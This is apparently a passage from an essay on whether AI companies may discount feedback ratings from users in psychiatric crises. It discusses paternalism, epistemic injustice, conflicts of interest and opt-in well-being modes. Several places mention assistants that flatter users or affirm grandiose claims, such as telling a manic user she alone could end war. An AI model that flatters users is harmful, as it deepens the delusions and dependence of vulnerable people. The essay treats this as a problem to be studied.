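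A company could do better by discounting a rating only when it has independent evidence that the answer tends to harm people in that situation, and a specific reason to think that this person can't judge the harm or would disown the wish behind the rating. The manic woman's rating meets both conditions if her messages make her state clear. The convert's meets neither, unless, for example, the leader of his group is pressing him for the money. The dying woman's fails the second condition even if frank answers harm some people who ask. The driver's meets both if she has said on a calm day that she wants to stop. For most ratings the company will have neither the evidence nor the reason, so it would give them their normal weight.

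### Disbelieving psychiatric patients

Discounting patients' ratings may do them an injustice even if it isn't paternalistic. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when a listener gives someone too little credibility because of prejudice against their social group. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) quotes her description of it as a wrong done to someone "specifically in their capacity as a knower". One of her examples is a white police officer who stops a Black driver and, out of prejudice, doesn't believe the car is his.

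Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017), in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, argue that people with mental disorders are especially exposed to this injustice. In one of their cases, a young man on a psychiatric ward in Munich said he was related to the Soviet leader. The consultant took this for a grandiose delusion, but it was true. In another, a hospital detained a former nun who had filled her house with smoke by burning incense to drive away evil spirits. A tribunal found that her beliefs were compatible with her faith, saw no evidence of psychosis and ended the detention. In a third, a suicidal man had stood near a cliff edge. Staff didn't trust him to stay in the hospital voluntarily, although his notes recorded that he had stayed voluntarily several times before. Crichton and colleagues conclude that doctors should believe psychiatric patients unless they have good reason not to.

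A company that dropped every rating from people who mentioned schizophrenia would repeat a mistake that Crichton and colleagues describe, in which a listener concludes from one delusion that none of a person's beliefs are credible. It would also lose information. Coyne notes that often only people in a situation can foresee how a decision will harm them. Users who found out might stop mentioning their symptoms. Crichton and colleagues report that some patients already hide psychotic symptoms for fear of detention and forced medication.

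But people can also lack credibility for good reason, as a known liar does. A company that doubts the man's judgment about the microphones because there is no sign of any in the flat is relying on evidence, not on prejudice about his diagnosis. Some critics fear that concern about injustice will make psychiatrists act as if they believed everything patients tell them. Kidd, Spencer and Harris (2023) reply that whether to believe someone is not a single, simple question. *Epistemic Justice and Psychiatric Clinical Practice* includes a defense of "believe patients" as a norm meant to correct a habit of treating their testimony as inherently unreliable. A company can respect that norm by starting from trust and doubting a judgment only when it has a specific reason to.

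The company should also apply the same standard to everyone else. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when the preferences attributed to them had been swapped. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A company that looked for errors only in patients' ratings would hold patients to a standard that many healthy raters would fail. Requiring the same two findings for every rating would be fairer, and could also lead the company to discount ratings from healthy users who reward flattery.

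### Treating unusual beliefs as illness

Doctors have sometimes diagnosed people as ill for wanting things the doctors disapproved of. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) cites "drapetomania", a disorder that Samuel Cartwright proposed in 1851 to explain why enslaved people wanted to be free. A company that discounted a user's ratings because the user's beliefs were strange could make a milder version of the same error.

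Nielsen and Osler (2026) explain in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that the usual signs of a delusion (certainty, resistance to correction and impossibility) don't clearly separate delusions from religious experiences, superstition or conspiracy theories, and that a delusion can lack all three signs. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) warns that sensational reports of "AI psychosis" could lead people to treat ordinary experiences as illness, which would draw attention away from those who are being harmed.

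Automated detection adds to the risk. Mehta and colleagues warn that classifiers can easily mistake religious, figurative, fictional or joking statements for delusions. They consider their own system unsuitable for diagnosis, screening or automated enforcement. They want any safety system based on such work to include human review and a way to contest its decisions.

A company can avoid some of this difficulty by judging the answer instead of diagnosing the user. The convert's assistant helped him choose charities without claiming that God had spoken to him. An assistant that told the manic woman she alone could end war would be making an unfounded claim whatever her diagnosis. Looking at answers might also reveal harm that a diagnosis would miss. Nielsen and Osler describe an "existential drift" in which people still feel connected to a shared reality through a chatbot while becoming absorbed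 in a private one. They think this can happen without psychosis or any delusional belief.

### Companies as judges in their own cause

The company discounting the ratings also has money at stake. Mill thought people should be free to advise others to do anything those others are free to do, but he was less sure about advisers who profit, such as the keeper of a gambling house. An AI company can gain from erring in either direction, like OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-4o. It could keep dependent users' praise and call this respect for their choices, or discard complaints about needless refusals and call this safety.

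Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company claims to defer to its raters while keeping most of the control. If the company quietly chose which users' ratings to count and then said that users had shaped the model, it would seem less responsible for the result than it was. Coyne also notes that designers who rely on their own judgment risk elitism and paternalism, though it is at least clear whom to hold responsible.

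Giving every rating equal weight is also a choice the company makes, and sometimes a profitable one, so it wouldn't remove the company's influence. Defenders of "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options, similarly argue that any way of presenting options makes people more likely to choose some of them. A company could reduce the conflict of interest by publishing its rules for discounting before it knows their effect on usage. Outside auditors could then check whether it discounts praise as readily as complaints.

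### Whether user choice works during an episode

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that every provider offer at least one mode trained for people's long-term well-being instead of their immediate approval. Users would opt in and choose the assistant's role: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks the problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them when it matters. Training could use answers to follow-up questions asked days or weeks later, and favor conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity.

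Critics could object that the proposal would let the company impose its own idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues reply that people choose the role themselves, can overrule the assistant or leave the mode, and get a brief reason whenever it pushes back. They concede that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface design still steer people, and they want auditors to examine these too. They were writing about well-being in a broad, non-clinical sense, and their safeguards work less well during a crisis or delusional episode.

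Letting users choose would suit the driver, who could pick the coach on a calm day. It would do little for someone whose first episode came without warning. The manic woman would presumably want the concierge if she were choosing now.

Being able to switch the coach off would protect the convert and the dying woman if it misjudged them, but it would also let the manic woman switch it off when she needed it most. A company could let people choose, while they are well, how long switching it off takes to come into effect. A one-day delay would outlast most peaks of suicidal intent, but not a manic episode that lasts weeks. Dworkin suggests that people who know they are prone to depression might agree in advance to short interventions against suicide. Arneson reads Feinberg as holding that a past voluntary choice can legitimately bind someone now. A delay long enough to outlast mania would amount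 to a self-binding directive, with the same risk of going out of date.

Transparency depends on which goals the assistant appeals to. Anderson and colleagues want it to explain its objections in terms of the user's stated goals or the evidence. It could remind the driver that she had asked it to stop after two questions. The manic woman's stated goal is the mission, so the assistant would have to mention an earlier goal, such as saving for a house, which she might now dismiss as thinking too small.

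Anderson and colleagues also want the assistant to watch for repeated reassurance seeking, growing certainty based on weak evidence, and disrupted sleep. It could then slow the conversation down, describe the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different mode. This could help someone who would never have chosen the coach during an episode. But it relies on the company to recognize the pattern, so wrong flags would again be a problem.

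The company could give users a similar choice about their ratings. Someone with bipolar disorder could ask it, while well, to ignore any thumbs-up from a week when they had barely slept, or to show them the conversation again a month later. Because the user would have consented, discounting those ratings would not be paternalism under Dworkin's conditions. Most people would probably never open such a setting, including nearly everyone who has not yet had a first episode, so the company would still have to choose a default for them.
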